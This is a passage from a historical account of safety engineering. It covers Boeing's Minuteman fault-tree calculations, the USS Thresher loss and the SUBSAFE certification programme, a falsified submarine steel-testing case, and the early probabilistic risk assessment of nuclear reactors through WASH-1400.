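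Ten years is about 87,600 hours, so the probability of one missile launching in that time is about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,200. Boeing multiplied this by 50 to cover a squadron, which gives about 4 per cent. If a launch required a third fault of the same kind, the squadron's risk would drop to about three in 100,000.

The 48 hours comes from one of Boeing's ground rules. Analysts assumed that a fault lasted 48 hours if normal maintenance would find and repair it. If only a periodic test would reveal the fault, they added the time between tests to the 48 hours. If one of the two faults in the example shows up only in a monthly test, it may last 768 hours, and the squadron's ten-year risk rises from 4 to about 30 per cent, although both parts are as reliable as before.

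Equipment that cannot launch a missile can still make a launch more likely. Crews had a light that came on if a missile's safety switch left the "safe" position. If the light failed, the switch could stay armed for a long time without anyone knowing. Bell therefore drew a separate fault tree for this status system.

Bell also worked out how much a crew would gain by monitoring only one of two components. If the crew cannot detect a failure in either component, a failed component stays broken until the end of the period. If the crew detects and repairs every failure of one component at once, the probability that both fail together drops only by half, because the other can still fail first and remain broken. Periodic checks help less, with nine evenly spaced checks reducing the probability by 45 per cent. To Bell's surprise, it made no difference whether the crew checked the more reliable component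 or the less reliable one.

According to *An introduction to fault tree analysis*, the full theory of how these probabilities change over time came almost ten years after Watson's work. Boeing's simpler version assumed constant failure rates and fixed repair times.

The tree also included events other than component failures, such as random noise on the cables forming a valid launch code. Bell modelled the noise as an endless stream of random ones and zeros reaching the missiles. The chance that a particular 56-bit code begins at any given point in the stream is one in 2⁵⁶, or about one in 72 million billion. Ten missiles would receive some four trillion bits in ten years, and Bell put the probability of a valid code in that time at 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, equivalent to one code in about 200,000 years. For the 1,000 Minutemen that the United States eventually deployed, the chance would be about 0.6 per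 cent every ten years. Such a code would not launch a missile by itself while the safety switch was on "safe".

Bell's engineers cautioned against taking such numbers too literally. They had assumed that components fail at a constant rate, which leaves out early defects and wear. They warned that people tend to trust a number once it exists, "forgetting [its] shaky foundations". They called their own figures "not sacred" but thought them still useful for finding the critical areas.

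### When one fault appears twice

The formula for an AND gate assumes that the faults are independent. In a large tree, the same fault often appears in several branches, and an analyst who simply works upward from gate to gate will then get the wrong answer. Boeing warned about this error and showed how to correct it. Suppose that an accident requires both of two conditions. The first is *A* or *B*, and the second is *A* and *C*:

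(*A* + *B*) · (*A* · *C*)

If each fault has a probability of 0.01, the first branch has a probability of about 0.02 and the second 0.0001, and multiplying them gives 2 × 10⁻⁶. This is too low, because whenever *A* and *C* have both happened, *A* alone satisfies the first condition. The whole expression therefore reduces to *A* · *C*, which has a probability of 10⁻⁴, 50 times higher.

The error can be much larger when the parts are more reliable. Ericson gives the example of (*A* + *B*) · (*A* + *C*), where each fault has a probability of two in a million. Multiplying the probabilities of the two branches gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Since *A* alone satisfies both conditions, the true figure is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, 125,000 times higher.

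Counting a shared fault twice does less harm at an OR gate, where it makes the system look slightly more dangerous than it is. Boeing therefore concentrated on AND gates. An analyst could remove the error completely by simplifying the Boolean expression before calculating. A quicker method was to assume that the shared fault was certain to happen in every branch but one, which overstates the risk.

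Boeing also warned against dropping a shared fault because it looks negligible. If, in the earlier expression (*A* + *B*) · (*A* + *C*), *B* and *C* each have a probability of one in 1,000 and *A* has a probability of only one in 100,000, then *A* adds just 1 per cent to the probability of either branch. But leaving *A* out makes the probability of the accident seem to be one in a million, when it is really 11 in a million.

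Ericson's example from an aircraft shows how hard a shared fault can be to find. The aircraft had three redundant ways to receive a "fly up" command, which tells the pilot or the autopilot to climb. If each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a billion. But 15 levels down the tree, the analysts found the same relay in all three branches. If that relay stuck, it could disable all three, so the real probability was closer to one in 1,000. Analysts who had stopped near the top of the tree because three safeguards seemed enough would have missed it.

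Boolean algebra can deal with a repeated fault only if the analyst gives it the same label each time. With seven companies drawing trees, two of them could easily give the same power supply different names. Common-cause failures are harder to find because the faults are different. Two relays may fail because they come from the same bad batch or sit in the same overheated cabinet, but the tree shows two separate events, and the AND formula treats them as independent. The analyst has to think of the bad batch or the heat and add it as a cause under both relays. Boeing asked contractors to investigate anything that might affect the system's sensitive parts, but it had no way to calculate the effect of causes that nobody had identified.

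### From Minuteman to Seattle and beyond

According to Ericson, David Haasl of Boeing recognised in 1963 how useful the method could be for system safety, and the company applied it to the whole Minuteman system from 1964. The first technical papers on fault trees were presented in June 1965 at a system safety symposium in Seattle, which Boeing and the University of Washington sponsored. Boeing began to use the method on commercial aircraft about a year later. It also spread to nuclear reactors, and from 1975 Haasl helped teach it to staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). IEEE notes that fault trees now have an international standard, IEC 61025.

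Large fault trees were difficult to calculate. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a booklet for managers and designers, explains that a tree with 100 gates typically has thousands of paths from the bottom to the top, and one with 200 gates has millions. Boeing therefore had a computer simulate missions with random failures and record which combinations caused the top event. But estimating a probability of one in 100,000 required about ten million simulated missions, or some 275 hours of computer time. Boeing cut this to about 17 minutes by making failures far more frequent in the simulation and reducing the weight of each one to compensate.

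The booklet works through the example of an imaginary aircraft that loses its steering during take-off. The first simulation gave 0.012 losses per 100,000 flying hours and identified the most likely causes, among them loose parts jamming the rudder pedals and a valve that could seize the whole steering system. The analysts then assumed several improvements, such as a protective cover over the pedal linkage, and ran the simulation again. The rate fell by nearly two-thirds, to 0.0043. Part of this gain came from the assumptions, since the analysts had simply made one redesigned linkage ten times more reliable than the old one. But the first simulation had at least shown them which parts to improve.

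The effect of fault trees on Minuteman itself is harder to establish. Boeing claims that they helped designers remove or control many hazards before any accident happened, and that the Air Force rated Minuteman the safest missile of its kind. But the company had an interest in praising its own method. Minuteman's solid fuel would also have made it safer than Atlas or Titan even without fault trees.

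### What the ground rules leave out

Boeing told its contractors to assume that failures occur at random, and to start from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". Without such a starting point, analysts would have to consider every mistake anyone could make in designing, wiring or using the missile. Some other rules were designed to exaggerate the danger. For example, if a false signal could reach the missile only through a working circuit, analysts assumed the circuit worked.

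But the starting point ignores the possibility that the design is wrong. If one unit sends a test signal that another accepts as a launch command, both may be working as specified, so there is no component failure rate to enter at the bottom of the tree. Boeing's multiplication by 50 works for random failures, which are unlikely to occur in two missiles at once, but a design error is present in every missile of that design and could affect all 50 as soon as the right conditions arose.

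This is why Leveson objects to fault trees and other methods of finding possible accidents by looking for failures. The difficulty is clearest with software, because it does not wear out. A program with a wrong instruction executes it every time the conditions for it arise, so the program has no failure rate in the sense that a relay does.

Bell's treatment of unlikely failures shows that the problem extends beyond software. When its engineers could not estimate a failure's probability but judged it exceedingly unlikely, they set the probability to zero. If that failure was an input to an AND gate, they could ignore the gate and everything below it. A mistaken judgment could therefore remove a whole path to a launch from the calculation, and no one could detect the omission from the final number.

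Defenders of the method can reply that Boeing considered a fault tree extremely useful for finding the weak points in a design, whether or not anyone calculated a probability. A tree can also include design errors. Ericson distinguishes a failure, in which a component breaks, from a fault, which also includes a component that works correctly but at the wrong time because something has commanded it to. His trees can include human mistakes and software errors. Boeing also told analysts in its booklet to consider human error, both deliberate and accidental, and used flight simulators to estimate how well crews would cope with emergencies.

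One of Ericson's exercises supports this reply. A warhead arms only if four switches are all closed, but a computer controls all four, so a software fault appears under every switch in the fault tree. If one wrong instruction can close them all, they provide little more protection than one switch would. An engineer can see this from the diagram and add an independent control without knowing how likely a software fault is.

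Leveson's objection is therefore much stronger against the safety constant than against the tree. If the tree omits a design error, the calculated probability is too low by an unknown amount, but the weak points the analysts did find are still real. The tree still depends on what analysts can imagine. An analyst drawing one for the Mars Polar Lander could have written "software shuts down engines too early" in a box without realising that the legs might trigger the sensors as they unfolded, high above the ground. Leveson's own method, STPA, gives engineers a more systematic way to look for such errors. They start from the commands in a system and ask when each would be dangerous, even if no part has failed.

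## The loss of USS Thresher and safety by certification

In 1963, while Boeing was planning how to calculate the probability of an accidental missile launch, the US Navy lost USS Thresher, its most advanced submarine. The Navy responded with a safety programme called SUBSAFE. Inspectors ask for signed records showing that every critical part is made of the right material and that qualified people have installed and tested it as the rules require, but nobody estimates how likely a submarine is to sink.

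### How Thresher sank

USS Thresher was the first in a class of nuclear-powered attack submarines. According to published sources, it could dive to 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), while earlier American submarines were limited to 700. On 10 April 1963, after nine months of repairs and modifications at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, it made a test dive about 220 miles east of Cape Cod. At 9.13 a.m. the crew told their escort ship that they had minor difficulties and were trying to blow (force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air). The record quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *57-years later* shows a powerful low-frequency disturbance five minutes after that message, probably the hull collapsing. All 129 people aboard died, including 17 civilians.

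The exact cause is unknown. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), the admiral then responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements gave Congress the Navy's view of the likely sequence. A pipe joint failed and seawater flooded into the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. When the crew tried to blow the ballast tanks, moisture in the compressed air froze and blocked the pipes. The submarine grew heavier until it sank.

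Thresher had about 3,000 pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure, which workers had sealed with melted silver alloy instead of welding. A new ultrasonic test could find bad joints, but to avoid delaying the submarine, the shipyard tested only 145 of the joints it had not otherwise worked on. About 14 per cent failed. If the rest were no better, more than 400 joints were substandard.

Many senior officers believed that an old joint must be sound if it had survived more than 40 trips to full depth, explosive shock tests and a pressure test in the yard. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2023), submarine joints had recently failed six times after passing pressure tests. The 40 safe dives were also weak evidence, because they could not rule out a 7 per cent chance of disaster on each dive.

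Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* describes a joint that failed aboard Thresher in May 1961. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, then required welded joints in all nuclear systems exposed to seawater. His rule did not cover the rest of the submarine, although a leak from a pipe outside the reactor plant could sink it just as easily.

The ballast system had a different fault. Crews had tested such systems only for a few seconds at shallow depth. After the loss, the Navy's court of inquiry ordered a longer test on Thresher's sister ship Tinosa, then under construction. During the test, the air cooled as it expanded, and ice formed on the small strainers that kept dirt out of the valves. The ice crushed the strainers and repeatedly choked the airflow. Thresher's crew had checked before the trials that their own strainers were in place.

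### What the released documents add

James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a submarine of the same class, sued the Navy in 2019 for the court's records. The Navy began releasing them in September 2020 and had published more than 4,000 pages by 2023. Bryant said he was satisfied there had been no cover-up (*Skipper*, The Independent, 2021), but he and the volunteers working with him doubt that a burst pipe started the accident.

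An account published by the U.S. Naval Institute points to the pumps that cooled the reactor. The crew ran them at high speed, which required power from the submarine's steam-driven generators. If the generators stopped, the pumps stopped and the reactor shut itself down. At low speed, the pumps could have kept running on battery power. After a shutdown, the approved procedure told the crew to cut off steam to the engines. Rickover testified that the reactor would still have held enough heat to drive the submarine to the surface. The Navy had authorised a procedure for using this heat on its first ballistic-missile submarine but not on Thresher.

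Most of the evidence against a major flood is acoustic. The escort ship's crew heard compressed air and the collapse of the hull, but no rush of water. Bruce Rule, an acoustics expert who briefed the court, said a recording from underwater microphones also lacked the strong resonance he expected from flooding. But the chart he used is missing, and the Navy released a different one. USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* adds that nobody would describe flooding at 1,300 feet as "minor difficulties". Bryant's group thinks smaller leaks and poor trim had already made the submarine too heavy.

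The court thought the accident probably began with flooding through a hole two to five inches wide, though it warned that people might come to accept conjecture as fact. According to the Daily Herald, the Navy stands by the court's conclusions. Whether flooding or an electrical fault came first, the ballast system failed when the crew needed it. If it was an electrical fault, better pipe joints would not have prevented the emergency, but a working ballast system might still have brought the submarine up.

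The papers also show that the crew was poorly prepared. In a drill at the pier, they took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak in the engine room. The submarine's chief engineer asked for more drills, but his superiors refused.

One release drew attention in 2021 because it included a report from USS Seawolf, which had joined the search. The War Zone's *USS Thresher's Crew May Have Survived Many Hours After Its Disappearance* noted that Seawolf had recorded 37 sonar pings and the sound of banging metal. Rule attributed these sounds to the searching ships, in a statement quoted in the online forum thread *Declassified comms with/from the USS THRESHER*. His explanation fits the disturbance at 9.18 better than the idea of survivors does.

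### What SUBSAFE covers

The Navy created SUBSAFE on 3 June 1963, 54 days after the accident, and issued its requirements that December. The programme aims to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure that the crew can surface if water does get in. It leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to other organisations. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), based on a study of the Navy's methods, notes that general hazards in new designs came under MIL-STD-882, so the same submarine could be subject to both SUBSAFE and a MIL-STD-882 safety programme.

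Engineers first mark out a certification boundary around the hull, the pipes that carry seawater, and the systems needed to recover from flooding. The Navy draws all of these in "boundary books" for each class of submarine. Applying the strictest rules only inside the boundary keeps their cost bearable.

Some of the rules changed submarine design. Thresher had no central controls for closing its main seawater valves, so later submarines received levers that closed them from one panel. They also received an emergency blow system with a shorter and less obstructed path from the air tanks to the ballast tanks.

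Other rules set out the proof the Navy needs to certify a submarine's design, materials, fabrication and testing. It accepts only "objective quality evidence", which means statements of fact about quality based on observations, measurements or tests that someone can verify. Leveson reports in *Engineering a Safer World* that SUBSAFE does not use probabilistic risk assessment, because its results usually cannot be verified.

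The series formula shows why a numerical target like the one for nuclear weapons would have been hard to apply to the pipes. If a submarine has 3,000 joints and any one of them can sink it, a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a dive requires each joint to fail no more than about once in three million dives. A shipyard could not demonstrate such a low failure rate, but it could show that a qualified worker had made each joint by an approved method and that the joint had passed its test.

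### When a record is missing

Suppose a shipyard replaces a length of seawater pipe in the engine room of a certified submarine. Because the pipe lies inside the certification boundary, the yard must open a "re-entry" record that identifies the work and the standard it must meet. The new pipe needs papers showing that it is made of the specified material. The welder must be qualified in the welding procedure used, and the inspector's instruments must be calibrated. Those who authorise, perform and certify the work all sign for it. A reviewer who did not do the job then checks that the papers are complete before the yard closes the record.

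If the form recording the weld's test is lost, the weld cannot be certified as it stands, even if it is perfect and the inspector remembers testing it. Sullivan told Congress that without the evidence "there is no basis for certification, no matter who did the work", and NASA summed up the rule as "no certification, no submarine". The yard can test the weld again if it can still reach it, or cut it out and start over. Otherwise it must ask the Navy's technical authority for a formal waiver, and the engineers there must identify the risk and judge it acceptable. The manager who needs the submarine back on time cannot grant the waiver.

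Thresher sailed even though its pressure-test records were so poor that the court of inquiry could hardly tell which joints the yard had tested.

The Navy also requires periodic inspections of the hull and other critical items to keep a submarine certified, and it can forbid the submarine to submerge if the crew or shipyard misses one.

Certification shows that a submarine meets the requirements, but not that the requirements are good enough. A signed form confirming that Thresher's strainers were in place would have been accurate and verifiable, even though the strainers helped to disable the ballast system. SUBSAFE therefore depends on engineers who understand the whole submarine and revise the rules when they learn something new. They made 37 changes to the rules in the first 11 years.

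### Three separate authorities

The programme splits responsibility among three groups, an arrangement its staff call the "three-legged stool". Programme managers answer for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality. A technical authority sets the standards and decides which designs are acceptable, and the managers may choose only from those designs. A safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE, audits the work and can challenge the other two groups. When a manager presents a submarine for certification, representatives of the other two groups must be present and agree, and any of the three can stop the process until an issue is resolved.

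MIL-STD-882E lets a programme manager accept a medium risk alone, but a SUBSAFE manager cannot do so even for a single weld. However, the three groups that share authority under SUBSAFE all belong to the Navy, and its top commanders can still overrule the system, as they did with USS Scorpion.

One kind of audit examines a particular submarine's records and a sample of its equipment. The other examines how a shipyard, a contractor or the Navy's headquarters works. According to Leveson, a team has 20 to 30 members, about 80 per cent of them from other places that do SUBSAFE work. Auditors must base each finding on a clear violation of a requirement or label it an "operational improvement", which makes it harder for anyone on the team to pursue a personal grievance.

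The Navy broadened its audits in 1986 because the SUBSAFE programme had begun to decay. Until then it had audited only individual submarines. After a series of incidents involving SUBSAFE components, senior reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger that January added urgency. None of the incidents had sunk a submarine, so losses alone would not have revealed the decline.

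### The record before and after 1963

Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. Leveson counts 15. The only loss since 1963 has been USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, and no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has been lost. The contrast is often overstated. For example, a witness told the Senate Energy Committee that no American submarine had been lost in the 48 years since the programme began, which overlooks Scorpion.

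Scorpion was uncertified because the Navy had been in a hurry. It was due for a major overhaul in 1967, but the Chief of Naval Operations approved a shorter one and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections. Scorpion therefore went without the new emergency blow system and central valve controls. SUBSAFE had added to the time pressure because its stricter standards had made parts such as seawater pipes scarce.

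According to Leveson, Scorpion was most likely lost because one of its own torpedoes exploded, though some people blame a Soviet attack. Sullivan said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. If so, the cause of the loss, rather than the missing certificate, justifies leaving Scorpion out when judging how well the programme prevents flooding, since a certified submarine could have had the same explosion.

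The average of one loss every three years also exaggerates the danger just before SUBSAFE. Of the 15 losses on Leveson's list, 12 happened by the end of 1944 and only three in the 18 years after the Second World War. Of those three, Cochino sank after a battery explosion in 1949 and Stickleback after a collision in 1958. Only the third, Thresher, was the kind of loss SUBSAFE was designed to prevent. If such accidents had continued at a rate of one every 18 years, there would still have been about a 7 per cent chance of none between 1963 and 2010. Even this figure overstates the evidence that SUBSAFE worked, because the earlier rate is based entirely on the accident that prompted the programme.

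The Navy also approved the emergency propulsion procedure for all its nuclear submarines and worked out safe speeds for each depth. It retired its diesel submarines, and after the Cold War it built far fewer new submarines, which meant fewer first dives. The record is consistent with SUBSAFE having prevented several disasters, but it is not enough to separate the programme's effect from the effects of these other changes. The stronger argument for SUBSAFE is that it corrected specific faults that investigators had found on Thresher and Tinosa.

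### The falsified steel tests

A system that relies on records is vulnerable to false ones. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which Bradken bought in 2008, made steel castings for submarine hulls. The Navy required strength and toughness tests on each batch to ensure the steel would not fail in events such as a collision. From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, changed failing results into passing ones.

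The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports falsified results for more than 240 batches, about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy. They affected 30 submarines. This was a common-cause failure, since one person's dishonesty weakened the evidence for all 30.

Neither the Navy's audits nor the shipbuilders' checks exposed the fraud in 32 years. A laboratory employee noticed altered test cards in May 2017. Bradken told the Navy but then misleadingly suggested that the discrepancies were not fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). The company paid the $10.8 million in 2020 and accepted responsibility under an agreement that deferred its prosecution. Thomas pleaded guilty in 2021. The judge called it a crime of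 pride, committed by someone who thought "she knew better than those who set the standards", and in February 2022 sentenced her to 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine.

A probability calculation would not have caught the fraud either, because analysts would have used the same false strength figures for the steel. Reading the paperwork for every casting would have revealed nothing if the forms were complete and the numbers high enough. The Navy needed independent tests. About half of the castings had falsified results, so an inspector who retested the steel from five castings chosen at random would have had a 97 per cent chance of including at least one with falsified results.

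None of the 30 submarines is known to have sunk or failed because of the steel, but the tests were meant to cover collisions and combat, which few submarines experience. By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the danger the castings posed. It left some of the substandard parts in service and now has to monitor them.

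## Civil nuclear power and the question of how safe is safe enough

When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began to license civilian power stations in the 1950s, it had to tell the public how likely an accident was, which the Navy did not have to do when it certified a submarine. The reactors would stand near towns, and Congress and the residents wanted to know what an accident could do. The AEC first published an estimate of the damage, then spent nearly 20 years looking for a credible estimate of the probability, which it eventually produced using methods borrowed from missile programmes. It then had to decide in public how small the probability had to be, a question that missile engineers had mostly settled among themselves.

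### A worst case without a probability

In 1957 Congress was preparing a law under which the government would pay part of the damages after a reactor accident, and it wanted to know how large those damages could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government laboratory on Long Island, made the estimate in a report called WASH-740. In its worst case, a reactor near a large city lost its cooling water, every safeguard failed, and half of the radioactive fission products in the fuel escaped. The laboratory estimated that this would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

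Such an upper limit is useful to an insurer, but people who live near a reactor also need to know how likely the accident is. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), no commercial nuclear station was operating in the United States in 1957, so nobody had the engineering information to calculate a probability. The AEC polled experts instead. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some refused to give a figure because they thought it would encourage the belief that the probability could be known. The AEC settled on "exceedingly low", or about one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that no one would ever know the exact value.

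The reassurance depended entirely on that guess. At a risk of one in a million, 100 reactors would cause an average of one death every three years. If the experts had underestimated the risk by a factor of 1,000, the average would be 340 deaths a year.

Opponents of nuclear power quoted the estimate of 3,400 deaths for years. In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which strongly supported the industry, asked for an update, expecting newer safety systems to lower the estimate. The AEC's head of reactor research had warned that they might not, and he was right. Reactors were now larger and contained more fission products, which raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths.

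The AEC tried to put this figure in context by estimating the probability of a major accident. Wellock describes two estimates. The first, based on very little operating data, was that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation, which would still allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. The second combined judgment, failure data and system diagrams, and gave a probability between one in 100 million and one in ten million billion a year. The results differed by a factor of at least 200,000. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update. It released the papers only in 1973, after a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

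### Design-basis accidents and defence in depth

Without a usable probability, the AEC relied on a deterministic approach. Regulators listed the accidents they considered credible, such as the rupture of a main cooling pipe, and called them design-basis accidents. To get a licence, a company had to show, using pessimistic assumptions, that its reactor could withstand each of them. The fuel's metal casing had to stay below a set temperature and the containment building below a set pressure, and a person at the site boundary could receive no more than a set dose of radiation.

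The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) compares this approach with the three questions of a risk assessment. Regulators answered "What can go wrong?" with a fixed list and "How likely is it?" mostly without numbers. They calculated rigorously only for "What are the consequences?" But calling an accident "credible" was an implicit judgment about its probability. Regulators treated the loss of a station's outside electricity as credible and a meteorite strike as not credible, without specifying how likely an accident had to be to count.

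The second part of the approach was defence in depth, which means protecting the public with several layers so that no single failure can cause a disaster. A reactor has four physical barriers: the ceramic fuel pellets, which hold most of the fission products; the metal tubes that enclose the pellets; the steel reactor vessel and its pipes; and the containment building around the vessel. Regulators also count as layers the measures to prevent accidents, emergency systems to limit them, a site away from towns, and evacuation plans.

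Engineers can apply defence in depth without calculating anything, but it works well only if the layers do not fail together. In 1966, while reviewing two large reactors planned for Illinois and New York, the AEC's advisers realised that a melted core might burn through the steel vessel and then the containment, so a failure of the cooling system could breach every barrier in turn. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the molten fuel would keep going until it reached China.

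Some advisers wanted stronger containments and more varied safety systems. General Electric preferred to make the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would not melt. It also argued that regulators had concentrated on large design-basis accidents and overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. Clifford Beck, an adviser to the AEC's regulators, answered that the company did not appreciate the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". The AEC moved partway towards the company's position. Its 1965 draft rules had required the containment to survive a complete failure of the emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin".

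This change made the case for reactor safety depend on probabilities. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the industry could no longer claim the worst accident would do no harm outside the plant, and had to argue instead that such an accident was too unlikely to matter.

A dispute over emergency shutdowns showed how widely estimates of such probabilities differed. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisers, estimated that a reactor would fail to shut down about once in 1,000 demands. Since a typical reactor needed a rapid shutdown about once a year, 1,000 reactors would have about one such failure a year. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. The estimates differed mainly because Epler had allowed for common-cause failures, such as a manufacturing defect shared by all the relays. Such a defect had already disabled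 the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the AEC, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

The dispute led the AEC's staff to write down an informal target of a one-in-a-million chance of a major accident each year, and a tenth of that for any single kind of accident. As at Hanford, nobody could confirm from experience that a reactor met the target.

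### Farmer's curve

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, thought that regulators chose design-basis accidents arbitrarily. At a conference in Vienna in 1967, he proposed that they consider the whole range of accidents, from small and frequent to large and rare, and set a frequency limit that was lower for larger accidents. He measured size by the release of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid gland. On a graph of frequency against release, his limit was a line sloping downwards, and accidents below it were acceptable.

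The slope of the line expresses a view about large accidents. If only the average yearly release mattered, an accident ten times as large would have to be ten times as rare. Farmer believed that people dislike one large accident more than many small ones that do the same total harm, so he made the line steeper. For large releases it was roughly

*f* = *k*/*C*^(3/2)

where *f* is the highest acceptable frequency per reactor-year, *C* is the release in curies (a unit of radioactivity), and *k* sets the height of the line. A release ten times as large then has to be about 32 times as rare, and one 100 times as large has to be 1,000 times as rare. Suppose the line allows a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years. It then allows 100,000 curies only once in a million years, which reduces the average yearly release from such accidents from 1 curie to 0.1.

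The curve solved one problem with design-basis accidents, because regulators no longer had to class each accident as either credible or incredible. But comparing accidents with the line one at a time can mislead a regulator. Ten different accidents, each just below the line, together carry ten times the risk of one. An analyst can also make a single accident look more acceptable by dividing it into ten variants and plotting each separately. Regulators can avoid both errors by adding up the risks of all the accidents and comparing the total with a limit, but this requires analysing the whole plant.

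Farmer set the height of his line using international standards for the health effects of iodine-131, but this was still a decision about how much harm people should accept. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later headed the engineering school of the University of California in Los Angeles, thought he could find the answer in how people already behaved.

### Starr and his critics

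Starr set out his method in "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", published in *Science* in 1969. He assumed that society had, by trial and error, reached an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of established activities, so an analyst could use accident statistics and economic data to work out what people accept. He measured risk as deaths per person-hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of activities that people choose, such as skiing or flying a private aeroplane, by how much they spent on them. For activities that others largely control, such as electricity supply, he used the contribution to a person's income.

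Chauncey Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. People who live beside a power station have to rely on its operators and cannot limit the risk themselves the way a climber can by turning back when the weather worsens. Starr also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

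Starr thought that people used the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick. That risk averaged about one in a million per hour, and the risks of many sports were close to it. Over a year of 8,760 hours, one in a million per hour comes to nearly 1 per cent. Dividing by Starr's ratio of 1,000 gives about one in 110,000 a year for someone exposed to an involuntary risk all the time. This is only an illustration, since the ratio applies to activities with equal benefits, but it shows how much a threshold depends on the unit of time. Starr also reckoned that to protect its investment in a reactor, a company would have to make the reactor much safer than the public required.

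The weak point of Starr's method is its assumption that people accept the risks they live with. They may not know about a risk, or may have no affordable way to avoid it. A worker who takes a dangerous job because there is no other has not shown that the danger is reasonable. The method also treats past failures to regulate as evidence of what regulators should allow.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the assumption in "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978) by surveying 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and their spouses. Participants judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, surgery, motor vehicles and nuclear power, and said how much safer each would have to be to become acceptable. They considered the existing risk too high for most of them. The risks they perceived had little relation to the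 benefits they perceived, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's idea that society had already balanced the two.

The results supported part of his argument. The level of risk that participants found *acceptable* did rise with the benefits, and they held involuntary risks to a stricter standard. But other qualities mattered too, including whether a danger was new, poorly understood, dreaded or able to kill many people at once. Nuclear power scored badly on all of these, and participants placed it among the riskiest of the 30, although it had caused very few known deaths.

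The 76 participants were not a representative sample of the public, so a regulator cannot use their answers to set a threshold. The answers are better evidence that Starr had inferred too much from behaviour, since even a small group of well-informed people did not endorse the risks they lived with. If a new reactor is expected to cause as many additional deaths as an old coal mine, its neighbours can reasonably object that they never agreed to the mine's death rate.

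### How WASH-1400 joined two kinds of tree

By 1970 the AEC needed an estimate of the probability of a severe reactor accident for political reasons as well. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update of WASH-740, the AEC refused but promised him a new study. It was also leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental assessments because it considered them too improbable, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted to see the evidence. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the study, and Saul Levine of the AEC's staff ran it day to day. The work took about 60 people three years and cost some $4 million.

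The study was independent of the AEC's operating and regulatory divisions, but its sponsors had strong hopes for the result. Commissioner James Ramey said he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of even one life. In September 1973, nearly a year before the draft appeared, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the study to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) credits many of its methods to the Department of Defense and NASA. Sandia supplied analysts, as did Boeing, which had combined the Minuteman fault trees. By then NASA was losing confidence in the numbers from its own fault trees because they were so uncertain, which gave opponents of nuclear power an argument against the study.

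Rasmussen's team first planned to rely on fault trees alone. These worked well for a single system, such as the emergency cooling, but the analysts could not easily use them to follow an accident through several systems that affected one another. They therefore added event trees, which they adapted from business decision trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and moves forwards, branching on whether each successive safeguard works. At each branching point, the analysts used a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure, to calculate the probability that the safeguard would fail.

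Suppose that a large cooling pipe breaks with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, or once in 10,000 years. The emergency cooling then fails with a probability of 10⁻², and the containment with a probability of 10⁻¹. If the failures are independent, the tree has four outcomes:

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Approximate frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Holds | 10⁻⁴ |
| Works | Fails | 10⁻⁵ |
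| Fails | Holds | 10⁻⁶ |
| Fails | Fails | 10⁻⁷ |

Only the last outcome combines a melted core with an open path to the outside. Its frequency is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷, or once in ten million years.

If the cooling fails only when the electricity fails, and the systems protecting the containment need the same electricity, the probability of losing both safeguards is the probability of a single power failure, 10⁻². The accident frequency is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, ten times the original figure, although no component has become less reliable. If power failures cause only a tenth of the cooling failures, the frequency is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, still almost double the original figure.

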